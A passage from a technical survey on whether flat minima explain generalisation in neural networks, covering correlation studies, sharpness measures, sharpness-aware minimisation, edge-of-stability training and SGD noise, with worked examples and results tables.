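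The effect of architecture is clearest in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where flat solutions were guaranteed to generalise without biases but could fail on the same kind of data once biases were added. In ReLU networks with biases, input dimension also matters. With one input, a flat solution can go wrong only at the two ends of the data, but with many inputs almost all the data lie near the edge. The number of examples matters too. When the target is the product of two input entries and the network has no biases, flatness is enough for generalisation with on the order of d log d examples, where d is the input dimension. With only d examples, a separate neuron can still single out each one.

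In all the positive results, low curvature limits a norm of the function the network computes, such as the nuclear norm or the total change in slope. This works when each part of the model affects many training examples. Every Gaussian measurement of a matrix involves every entry, so no part of the matrix can be large without affecting the curvature. Measurements of single entries give a weaker guarantee. A ReLU neuron that is active for one example, or a weight that no training example involves, can be large while adding almost no curvature.

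How easily this happens depends on the data distribution. Ma and Ying's bound is useful when the inputs lie close to a low-dimensional surface that the training set covers well. When the data are uniform in a high-dimensional ball, a network can have exponentially many neurons that each respond to a few examples. Real images and text may be closer to the first case, but none of these theorems proves that for a network used in practice.

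## Whether flatness predicts which trained networks generalise

Theorems about flat solutions cover simplified models and worst cases, so researchers have also tested experimentally whether flatter networks generalise better. They train many networks, compute the sharpness of each, and compare it with performance on new data. In some studies flatness predicts performance well, in others it does not predict performance at all, and in a few the sharper networks do better.

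### Scoring a ranking

Most of these studies use the Kendall correlation, which compares two rankings of the same networks. Take every pair of networks and check whether the sharper one also has the higher test error. Then

τ = (number of pairs where it does − number of pairs where it does not) / (number of pairs)

τ is 1 if the flatter network always generalises better and −1 if it always generalises worse. If there are no ties, sharpness orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly, so τ = 0.4 means 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

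The result depends on which pairs go into the count. Suppose nine networks combine three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay:

| Learning rate | Sharpness with weak, medium and strong weight decay | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Medium | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Low | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

The flatter network does better in the 27 pairs with different learning rates and worse in the 9 pairs with the same learning rate, so pooling all 36 pairs gives τ = (27 − 9)/36 = 0.5. Although τ is positive, choosing the weight decay that gives the flattest network at a fixed learning rate will pick the worst network every time.

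The granulated Kendall correlation addresses this by computing τ for each training setting among networks that differ only in that setting, then averaging the results. In the example, τ is 1 when only the learning rate changes and −1 when only the weight decay changes, so the average is 0.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2020) used this method to evaluate more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks trained on small image datasets such as CIFAR-10. Measures of sharpness did better than measures based on the size of the weights. Two measures that combine sharpness with the norm of the weights scored 0.360 and 0.398, which means they ordered about 70% of the pairs correctly. As Cheng and colleagues point out, leaving out the norm hardly changed the scores. This fits poorly with the PAC-Bayes argument, under which sharpness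 and the norm together should work better than sharpness alone.

An average correlation can still hide a failure in one training setting. A measure with correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.6 in three settings averages 0.4, although it is misleading in the third. Later in 2020, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, by Dziugaite and colleagues, made this kind of criticism and argued that researchers should judge a measure by how well it holds up in every family of experiments, not by its average score.

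### Modern networks and shifted data

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested the relationship in larger networks, mostly transformers, the architecture behind large language models. It distinguished the strong claim that sharpness correlates highly with test error from the weak claim that the flattest networks generalise well, while sharp networks may do well or badly.

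They used adaptive sharpness, because rescaling individual weights leaves it unchanged. They computed it once on the network's ordinary scores and once after dividing the scores by their spread across classes, which also removes the effect of scaling the last layer. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set.

The first group was 56 image transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Normalised sharpness scores separated the networks trained with dropout or a similar technique, which switches off parts of the network at random, from those trained without it, but this division did not match test error. With ordinary scores, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error.

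The second group was 72 versions of CLIP, a network pretrained to match pictures with text, almost all trained further on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest error on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On three shifted datasets, made up of sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs, the sharper versions consistently did better.

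The third group was 50 copies of the language model BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. All did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. On one set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between error rate and sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

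These networks differ from the ones in the 2020 studies in architecture, data and how closely they fit the training set. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore went back to CIFAR-10, trained 200 residual networks and 200 image transformers, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks trained with the same kinds of image augmentation, flatter ones generalised clearly better. When they pooled the groups, the correlation fell to 0.30 in one case and −0.36 in another. For the transformers it was weak even within groups, and with ordinary scores it was −0.68. They concluded that neither the strong nor the weak claim holds in general.

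### Which property of the curvature to measure

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures themselves. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a model simple enough to solve, a linear model whose coefficients are products βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ of two weights each. For suitably prepared data and a suitable scaling of the weights, average-case sharpness at an exact fit equals, up to a constant,

|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_d|

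while worst-case sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. The solution (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 on both. The solution (½, ½, ½, ½) scores 2 on average-case sharpness and ½ on worst-case sharpness. Average-case sharpness therefore favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients, and worst-case sharpness favours evenly spread ones. Which of them predicts test loss depends on whether the true coefficients are mostly zero. In an experiment where 90% of 200 true coefficients were zero, the right measure reached a correlation of about 0.8, and the relation between the two measures could even be inverse.

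Two recent proposals use the whole spectrum of Hessian eigenvalues. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is distributed over directions. They divide each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the results pᵢ add up to 1, and define Rényi sharpness as

−(1/(1 − α)) · log(p₁^α + … + pₙ^α)

for a chosen positive α other than 1. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this is −log k, so a minimum counts as flatter if more directions share the curvature. Multiplying the Hessian by a constant changes nothing. For a single layer, rescaling whole layers changes nothing either.

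*Flatness After All?*, from 2025, proposes a soft rank of the Hessian. A soft rank is a count of directions in which steep ones count as nearly 1 and flat ones as nearly 0:

λ₁/(λ₁ + c) + … + λₙ/(λₙ + c)

where c sets the dividing line. Lau and colleagues' estimate of the learning coefficient is half of such a soft rank when the loss is exactly quadratic. In singular learning theory, a higher value means a higher test loss for Bayesian learning.

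The table applies four measures to three small spectra, with c = 0.1. A lower number means a flatter minimum.

| Eigenvalues | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Rényi sharpness | Soft rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | −1.39 | 3.64 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.04, 0, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.29 |

Rényi sharpness rates the minimum with four equal eigenvalues as the flattest, while the soft rank rates it as the sharpest. Both measures can correlate with performance on a particular set of networks, but the explanations behind them contradict each other.

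Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi sharpness on networks that differed in learning rate, optimiser and weight decay. The table gives the Kendall correlation with the loss gap (test loss minus training loss). The last column shows the better of two versions of adaptive sharpness.

| Data and network | Rényi sharpness, whole network | Trace of the Hessian | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
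| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 0.68 | −0.65 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 0.78 | −0.54 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 0.79 | −0.32 | −0.03 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.83 | −0.76 | 0.26 |

These correlations are much higher than those of the older measures, but Zhang and colleagues report the α that gave the highest correlation, which makes their measure look better. They also searched 13 radii for adaptive sharpness. For choosing α in advance, they recommend a value below 1 if the eigenvalues that matter form well-separated clusters and above 1 otherwise. The best α in hindsight fell on the recommended side in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. This supports the rule, but the rule only narrows the choice to one side of 1.

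The size of the changes to the weights matters at least as much as the formula for flatness. Cheng and colleagues compared two measures. The first is the trace of the Hessian, with each weight measured relative to its own size. The second is a finite-scale version, the average rise in loss when random noise is added to every weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. They counted how often the flatter of two networks had the larger loss gap, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

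| Networks | Pairs ordered wrongly by the trace | Pairs ordered wrongly by the finite-scale version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 21.2% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 19.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8% | 26.6% |

The rate of 84.8% corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about −0.70. So on the same transformers, flatness predicts a larger loss gap when flatness is measured by curvature and a smaller one when it is measured with large noise. Replacing the trace with the largest eigenvalue usually made much less difference than changing the scale.

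### Pairing sharpness with complexity

Cheng and colleagues suspected that Jiang and colleagues' combined measures scored poorly because they reduced sharpness and complexity to a single number. Their own score, the contradiction rate, considers only pairs in which one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and gives the share of those pairs in which that network still has the larger loss gap.

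For each type of network, they trained 48 to 60 versions with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01. They used both the norm of the weights and the function norm, which is the overall size of the network's scores on a fixed set of examples after subtracting the average score over classes. The function norm depends only on the function, so changing the weights without changing the function doesn't affect it. All the rates below use the trace or its finite-scale version.

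| Networks | Number | Trace and weight norm | Finite-scale and weight norm | Trace and function norm | Finite-scale and function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| Four architectures pooled, one optimiser | 152 | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Four architectures pooled, two optimisers | 309 | 64.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 6.6% |
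| WideResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |

The weight norm can work well for networks of one type but fails when different architectures are pooled, whereas the function norm still works. Across the four pooled architectures, a fitted weighted sum of finite-scale sharpness and the function norm accounted for 88% of the variation in the loss gap, compared with 17% when the weight norm was used instead. Adding the second optimiser lowered the 88% to 32%, but the contradiction rate stayed low, so the ordering can hold across optimisers even when no single formula fits.

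The contradiction rate makes the pairing look better than it is because it leaves out the pairs on which the two measures disagree. If two measures each order 80% of pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 68% of pairs and are both wrong on 4%, so the contradiction rate is 4/68, or about 6%. The error rate falls from 20% to 6% only because the method makes no prediction for the other 32%. For VGG13 with batch normalisation, finite-scale sharpness alone was wrong on 21.2% of pairs and the function norm alone on 24.1%. Independent mistakes would give a contradiction rate of about 8%, but the actual rate was 2.8%, so leaving out pairs could explain most of the improvement but not all of it. The fitted sum, which covers every network, also suggests that combining the two quantities helps. Together they explained 97% of the variation in the gap, compared with 82% and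 30% separately.

The combinations clearly fail for WideResNet without batch normalisation, where none of the 16 had a contradiction rate below 27.7%, hardly better than the 29.1% of the function norm alone. In the fitted sum of finite-scale sharpness and the function norm, sharpness had a negative weight, so at equal complexity the sharper networks had smaller generalisation gaps. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measures would help or a third factor is missing.

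### Which networks are in the comparison

Sharpness often falls as the learning rate rises, because gradient descent with large steps cannot settle at sharp minima. Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same pattern for adaptive sharpness, especially among networks trained with the same data augmentation. Flatness will therefore predict good performance when a high learning rate helps, as it does for residual networks trained from scratch, and bad performance when it hurts. Batch size, momentum and weight decay partly act through the same mechanism, since they also change the amount of noise in SGD. A study that varies all four settings may therefore test a single underlying cause many times.

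Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, tested whether flatness predicts generalisation with Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of rescaling the step for each weight. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with Muon, Adam and SGD, 64 times each. They then measured how closely adaptive sharpness and the accuracy gap followed a straight line, using the Pearson correlation. With a fixed learning rate, the correlation was between 0.45 and 0.69 for each optimiser, so sharpness accounted for 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap.

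The relation between flatness and the accuracy gap did not hold across optimisers. At a fixed learning rate, Muon's solutions had an average adaptive sharpness of 0.82, compared with 2.06 for SGD and 1.93 for Adam, but its accuracy gap was not correspondingly smaller. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, as in normal practice, Muon's solutions were the sharpest (0.71, against 0.32 for SGD and 0.56 for Adam), yet Muon had the best validation accuracy, 94% against 92% for both others. The correlation within each optimiser also disappeared, so flatness predicted the gap only at a fixed learning rate, where networks trained worse and SGD reached just 80%.

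Muon also weakens the argument that the learning rate limits sharpness. Čović and colleagues measured curvature relative to the optimiser's own steps, which for Adam stays near a threshold set by the learning rate. With Muon, it rose well above the corresponding threshold without training diverging, and they do not know Muon's real limit.

The optimiser mattered in language models too. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on Wikipedia text. They used 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size each for SGD and SGD with momentum, and 36 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. With AdamW, the largest Hessian eigenvalue correlated strongly and negatively with the loss gap, so flatter models tended to have larger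 gaps.

They propose the sharpness dimension instead. At the edge of stability, the weights keep moving around a set of points, and the dimension describes how complicated that set can be. To compute it, they order the logarithms of the factors |1 − ηλ| for all the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and add them up until the next one would make the sum negative. The dimension is the number of terms added, plus the sum divided by the absolute value of the next logarithm. If the logarithms are 0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, the first three add up to 0.1 and adding the fourth would make the sum negative, so the dimension is 3 + 0.1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. They prove that a version of this number, based on averages and worst cases over the whole set, bounds the largest generalisation gap in the set.

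In the GPT-2 experiments, estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlation with the gaps across the three optimisers. Some of that correlation may come from the learning rate η, which is part of the formula and was one of the settings the experiments varied. The formula also uses the factor 1 − ηλ, which describes plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales the step for each weight, so for AdamW the estimate is not the dimension in the theorem.

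In an experiment with a five-layer network on MNIST, the measure that best predicted generalisation depended on whether the trained networks were grouped or pooled. When they were grouped by learning rate and by batch size, several measures did about equally well, and one based on the path of the weights was slightly better. When all 25 networks in the grid were pooled, the sharpness dimension did best.

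All these studies compare networks trained on the same task. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* argues that networks that learn different functions may differ in sharpness for that reason alone. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) work out one such case in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. Their target functions take T bits as input and are sums of ω parity functions, each of which depends on whether the number of ones among D chosen bits is even. They construct a small transformer that computes such a function exactly, and prove that the trace of its Hessian is at most of order ωD³. A PAC-Bayes bound then covers every exact fit whose weight norm and sharpness under noise are no larger than those of this transformer. In their experiments, the trained transformers had weight norm and sharpness under noise about a hundred times smaller than the constructed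 one.

For T = 20, D = 2 and ω = 10, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 training examples, out of about a million possible inputs, when one term is replaced by a measured estimate. The purely mathematical version needs about two billion examples, far more than the number of possible inputs. The result suggests why functions with a large D are hard for transformers to learn, but it does not rank two networks trained on the same function.

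### Loss gap, error rate and shifted data

Studies also differ in the quantity they try to predict from flatness. Cheng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the loss gap, Čović and colleagues use the accuracy gap, and Andriushchenko and colleagues focus on test error. These quantities can move in different directions, because cross-entropy depends on how confident a network is as well as on whether it is right.

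Suppose a two-class network misclassifies 5% of new pictures, each time scoring the wrong class 5 higher than the right one. Each mistake adds about 5 to the total loss, so the average test loss is about 0.25 if the loss on the other pictures is negligible. Doubling all the scores changes no predicted label, so the error rate stays at 5%, but the test loss rises to about 0.50. Greater confidence also lowers the curvature at the training examples, as it did for relative flatness. The more confident network therefore has a flatter minimum and a larger gap between training and test loss, with the same test error.

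This effect could explain some of the negative correlations between curvature and the loss gap, including those in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and in GPT-2 with AdamW. Rényi sharpness divides by the trace, so it does not change when confidence shrinks all the eigenvalues by the same factor, which may partly explain why its correlations stayed positive. The function norm grows with confidence, so its success in predicting the loss gap may not extend to the error rate. Confidence can't explain all the negative correlations, because Andriushchenko and colleagues also found them with test error, which does not change when the scores are doubled.

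On shifted data, sharper networks can generalise better than flatter ones, for a reason that has little to do with the shape of the loss. The CLIP versions started from features learned on a much larger data set than ImageNet. Further training with a high learning rate gives flatter minima, but it also changes those features more, and the original features work better on sketches and renditions. The sharper versions did better because they had stayed closer to the original network.

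## Whether making a minimum flatter improves generalisation

Flatness and test error can be correlated because something else, such as the learning rate, affects both. To find out whether flatness itself matters, researchers change it deliberately and check whether test error changes too.

Rescaling two layers of a ReLU network can make its minimum arbitrarily sharp, as measured by plain curvature, without changing the network's function or its test loss. Any intervention that changes the test loss must change the function, and it usually changes other things too, such as the size of the weights or the network's confidence. It is therefore more useful to ask whether training methods that favour flat minima find functions that do better on new data.

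Even if methods that flatten minima improve generalisation, flatness may not be the reason. Suppose a penalty on sharpness also stops the network from memorising wrong labels. Networks trained with the penalty will do better, but lowering sharpness another way may not help, and two networks with equal sharpness may differ widely in test error. Penalising a quantity during training can therefore improve generalisation even if that quantity does not explain why some networks generalise better than others. Flatness would explain this only if it helped however it was produced.

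### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

The best-known method of this kind is SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), from Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. They start from a PAC-Bayes argument that bounds the test loss by the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². They replace that term with ordinary weight decay and minimise

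max L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, plus a multiple of ‖w‖²

Finding the true maximum at every step would take too long, so each update approximates it on one batch of examples:

1. Compute the gradient g of the batch loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient g′ of the same batch loss at this new point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary training step with g′ in place of g, so that w becomes w − ηg′.

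The exact derivative of the maximum would include second derivatives, because the uphill move depends on w. Foret and colleagues leave them out, and including them made the results worse in an initial experiment. Each update needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as a step of SGD.

In the two-weight model, take w = (2, 0.505), ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.01. The gradient is (0.010, 0.040), and the uphill move leads to (2.024, 0.602), raising the loss from 0.0001 to 0.048. The gradient there is (0.263, 0.885), and the update gives (1.997, 0.496). The weights have crossed the hyperbola, and they keep crossing it because the uphill move always has length ρ, however small the gradient is.

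The weights also drift along the hyperbola. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, but near the hyperbola each SAM step shrinks it by a fraction of about 4ηρ², here 0.04%. After about 1,700 steps a² − b² has halved, and the weights end up hopping around (1, 1), where the larger eigenvalue is 4 instead of 8.5. SAM therefore flattens the minimum, but the model computes almost exactly y = x throughout, so the flattening brings no gain on new data.

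SAM did reduce test error in real networks. Foret and colleagues ran ordinary training for the same number of epochs as SAM and for twice as many, and for the CIFAR networks they reported the better of the two results. The table gives test error in per cent.

| Task | Network | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, 1,800 epochs | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, 1,800 epochs | 16.1 | 12.8 |
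| CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet with strong regularisation | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152, 200 epochs | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels randomised | ResNet-32 | 15.2 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels randomised | ResNet-32 | 73.8 | 22.1 |

The ImageNet results also allow a comparison with equal compute. ResNet-152 reached an error of 19.2% after 100 epochs of SAM and 20.3% after 200 epochs of ordinary training. For the smaller ResNet-50, SAM was slightly behind, with 22.5% after 100 epochs against 22.3% after 200 ordinary epochs. When both methods had twice as much compute, SAM was ahead, at 21.4% against 22.3%.

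SAM also lowered curvature. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

### Why the size of the batch matters

These results show that SAM lowers both sharpness and test error, but not that lower sharpness causes lower test error. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) compared three ways of perturbing the weights during training: random noise, the direction that most increases the loss on the whole training set, and the direction that most increases the loss on each batch of 128 examples. Only the last improved test error substantially.

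The PAC-Bayes argument predicts the opposite order. Its proof is about random noise, and replacing the average over the noise with a maximum only loosens the bound. Taking a separate maximum for each batch, the method that worked best, loosens it further.

Lowering m, the number of examples used for each uphill step, shifts SAM from penalising the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian towards penalising its trace. A short calculation shows this for a network with one output that fits its training data exactly under squared error. Within a small distance ρ, the highest loss on the whole training set is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For a single example, the Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals its trace. Averaging the highest loss for each example therefore gives ½ρ² times the trace of the full Hessian.

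Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two other explanations for the benefit of a small m:

- The single uphill step might find the maximum more accurately for small batches. It does, since for batches of 1,024 the true rise in loss can be ten times what one step finds. But taking ten steps instead of one did not improve test error.
- Small groups might strengthen the regularising effect of batch normalisation. But SAM with a small m still helped in networks that use group normalisation, which does not depend on the batch.

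They suggest that a small m changes which solution training reaches. For diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient is a product of weights, they prove that SAM picks better solutions than gradient descent on one class of problems, and that a small m strengthens the effect. According to *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (2024), the reason is still not fully understood. It describes the effect in diagonal networks as a stronger preference for solutions with few nonzero coefficients, which helps only if the true rule also has few nonzero coefficients.

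Flatness also did not predict which networks would have lower test error when their batch sizes differed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared networks trained by SAM in batches of 1,024 to networks trained by SGD in batches of 128, all to zero training error. The SAM networks were flatter, even with sharpness measured over batches of 128 examples, but their test error was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. When SAM and SGD used the same batch size, the flatter network had the lower test error.

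### Lower curvature without better performance

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested several ways of lowering the largest Hessian eigenvalue. They mainly used VGG11, an image classifier without batch normalisation, and trained it on CIFAR-10 until it classified 99% of the training images correctly. Within each experiment, every setting started from the same sets of initial weights.

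With batches of 100, raising the learning rate η lowered the eigenvalue and raised test accuracy, as the flat-minima view predicts. With batches of 5,000, the eigenvalue still fell, staying close to 2/η, but beyond some point test accuracy stopped improving. Some small-batch and large-batch runs ended with similar eigenvalues, but the small-batch runs were much more accurate.

Kaur and colleagues found the same pattern with SAM. Increasing ρ lowered the largest eigenvalue at both batch sizes, but accuracy improved only with small batches and fell slightly with large ones. Since only ρ varied, this is the closest of their experiments to changing flatness alone, and it counts against the largest eigenvalue as an explanation of generalisation. The result fits the finding that SAM needs a small m, because each large-batch uphill step used 5,000 examples. SAM helped at both batch sizes in a version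 of VGG11 with batch normalisation, though that test used only one random seed.

Raising the dropout rate steadily lowered the eigenvalue. In a small network on Fashion-MNIST, test accuracy improved up to a rate of 20% and then got worse. At 70%, the solution was flatter than at 10% but less accurate. Heavy dropout also makes it harder for a network to learn, so flatness was not the only thing the experiment changed.

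Batch normalisation, by contrast, left the largest eigenvalue nearly unchanged at most learning rates, but it raised accuracy when the learning rate was high and lowered it when the learning rate was low. Something other than the largest eigenvalue must account for these differences in accuracy.

These results concern one measure, which rescaling can change, and Kaur and colleagues say that the trace might behave differently. Adaptive sharpness avoids the rescaling problem, but it can change a lot with little effect on test error. *Convergence of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms using Increasing Batch Size* (2024) trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and found that as the batch size rose from 16 to 256, adaptive sharpness rose from 0.93 to 329.86, while test error stayed between 26.62% and 27.28%. A run whose batch size grew during training had the lowest error, 25.58%, although its sharpness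 of 1.34 was above that of the run with batches of 16. Batch size also changes the noise in the gradients, so another effect could have cancelled the harm from sharpness, but it seems unlikely to have done so this closely while sharpness varied 350-fold.

### SAM in 2026 and in language models

Researchers are still revising SAM. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes what its subtitle calls a more faithful and effective implementation. It cites variants that rescale the gradient for stability, penalise the size of the gradient directly, or use randomness to reduce computation. It also cites a 2025 paper reporting that SAM efficiently selects flatter minima late in training. This suggests that the second gradient may not be worth computing from the start.

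The case for SAM is weaker in large language models. Foret and colleagues tested it on images, with networks that go through the same training set hundreds of times. A language model trained on vast amounts of text usually has a very small generalisation gap, so a method that mainly narrows the gap can help little. SAM's second gradient at each step also halves the number of training steps possible with a fixed amount of computation. Flatter models also tended to have larger gaps in the measurements on GPT-2 with AdamW. SAM is more promising for further training on a small data set, where the model sees the same examples many times and can memorise them.

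### Flatness from large learning rates

Training affects flatness even without a penalty, because gradient descent can't settle at a minimum where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is above 2/η, with η the learning rate. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that neural networks still train successfully just above this limit, in a regime called the edge of stability. Matveev and colleagues describe the loss there as going up and down from step to step but falling over time, and faster than if the learning rate were lowered to stay within the limit.

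A larger learning rate gives flatter solutions, but also larger weights. Matveev and colleagues isolated the effect of the learning rate by training networks on the full gradient, from the same small initial weights, until the training loss reached a fixed value. Their basic network had two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units and was trained on 5,000 images. They found a critical learning rate of about 2/s, where s is the highest sharpness that training with infinitely small steps would encounter. Below this rate, the final sharpness and weight norm hardly changed. Above it, sharpness fell in inverse proportion to the learning rate.

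The solutions with the smallest norm never had the lowest test error. With squared error on MNIST, test error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate and rose for the flattest solutions. This pattern was weaker with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and absent with squared error on CIFAR-10.

A small model shows how the best solution can lie between the two extremes. Let

f(x) = w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂

and train it on one example, x = (1, 2) with answer 3, using half the squared error. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, so the right weights have w₁² = w₂² = 1. The exact fits satisfy w₁² + 2w₂² = 3, and the largest eigenvalue at each of them is 4(w₁² + 4w₂²). The table assumes an idealised training method that picks the exact fit with the smallest weights among those whose eigenvalue is at most 2/η. The last column is the average loss on new inputs whose entries are independent standard normal numbers.

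| Learning rate | Limit 2/η | w₁², w₂² | Sum of squared weights | Largest eigenvalue | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 0, 1.5 | 1.5 | 24 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1, 1 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 16 | 2, 0.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 0.625 |
| 0.167 | 12 | 3, 0 | 3 | 12 | 2.5 |

The exact fit with the smallest norm uses only the larger input, and the flattest one uses only the smaller input, while the true rule uses both. I chose these numbers so that one learning rate gives the true rule exactly, but Matveev and colleagues prove that these two solutions differ in this way for any example with positive, unequal inputs and a positive answer. In their simulations, gradient descent diverged before it reached the flattest solution, which may be why test error doesn't always rise at high learning rates. They also analyse a simple classification model in which the flattest solution does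 better than the one with the smallest norm.

The learning rate thus changes flatness and norm together, and an experiment that varies only the learning rate can't separate their effects.

Very large learning rates can also lead to flat regions where the network learns almost nothing. *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, describes methods by Galli, Bartolomaeus, Rauhut and colleagues that keep the step size close to the largest stable value from the start of training. Some runs entered the flattest regions early and stayed there, with accuracy close to random guessing, because the gradients for the hidden layers became tiny. Other runs stayed in slightly sharper regions and often reached high test accuracy. Limiting the largest steps turned failed runs into successful ones. The failed runs had not learned the training data either, so they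 show that flatness is not enough for good training, but not that flat minima generalise badly when they fit the training data exactly.

### What the noise in SGD favours

SGD adds noise to gradient descent, and many researchers have argued that this noise pushes the weights towards flat minima. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that it favours small gradients on individual batches instead, which is not always the same thing. They build on earlier results that, for small learning rates, SGD approximately minimises

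L(w) + (η/4) · (average of ‖g‖² over batches)

where g is the gradient on one batch. Among minima with equal training loss, SGD should therefore end where the batch gradients are smallest on average. At an exact fit every batch gradient is zero, so the second term only matters if the network can't fit all the labels, for example because they are noisy.

They solve this problem for deep linear networks with any number of layers. The smallest interesting case has two inputs, two outputs and two layers. The right answers are the inputs plus noise, with variance 1 on the first output and s² on the second. Consider the minima where the first layer multiplies the two inputs by p and q, and the second layer divides them by p and q again. For independent inputs with variance 1, the trace of the Hessian is

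2(p² + q² + 1/p² + 1/q²)

and the average squared gradient on single examples is

(1 + s²)(p² + q²) + 2/p² + 2s²/q²

If both outputs are equally noisy, s = 1 and the two expressions are identical. SGD then ends at the flattest minimum, p = q = 1, where the trace is 8. If s = 10, the squared gradient is smallest at p² ≈ 0.14 and q² ≈ 1.41, where the trace is 18.7. If s = 100, the trace where SGD ends is about 146. Uneven noise across the outputs can make SGD end at an arbitrarily sharp minimum, even though much flatter minima have the same training loss.

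Xu and colleagues also observed that more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in ordinary fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers. When they switched a linear network from SGD to the full gradient partway through training, its sharpness stopped rising, so the effect came from training on mini-batches. They suggest that language models face this kind of uneven noise because words such as "the" are easy to predict from their context but nouns and verbs are not.

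We can learn little about generalisation from this model because all the minima in the example compute the same function, so the sharp one that SGD reaches does exactly as well on new data as the flattest. The theory also assumes a small learning rate and doesn't cover the edge of stability. Xu and colleagues note that the bias towards sharp minima might disappear at very large learning rates.

### Pushing networks away from flat minima

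If flatness is necessary for generalisation, preventing it should make generalisation worse. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, first looked at grokking (delayed generalisation). They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and tracked relative flatness in its last layer. This measure, which is lower for flatter minima, stayed high while the network memorised and dropped sharply as it began to generalise.

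They then rewarded sharpness by subtracting a multiple of relative flatness from the training loss, since a high value of that measure means a sharp minimum. In all four tests, training accuracy still came close to 100%, but validation accuracy was lower than in ordinary training.

| Task | Network | Validation accuracy, ordinary training | Validation accuracy, sharpness rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
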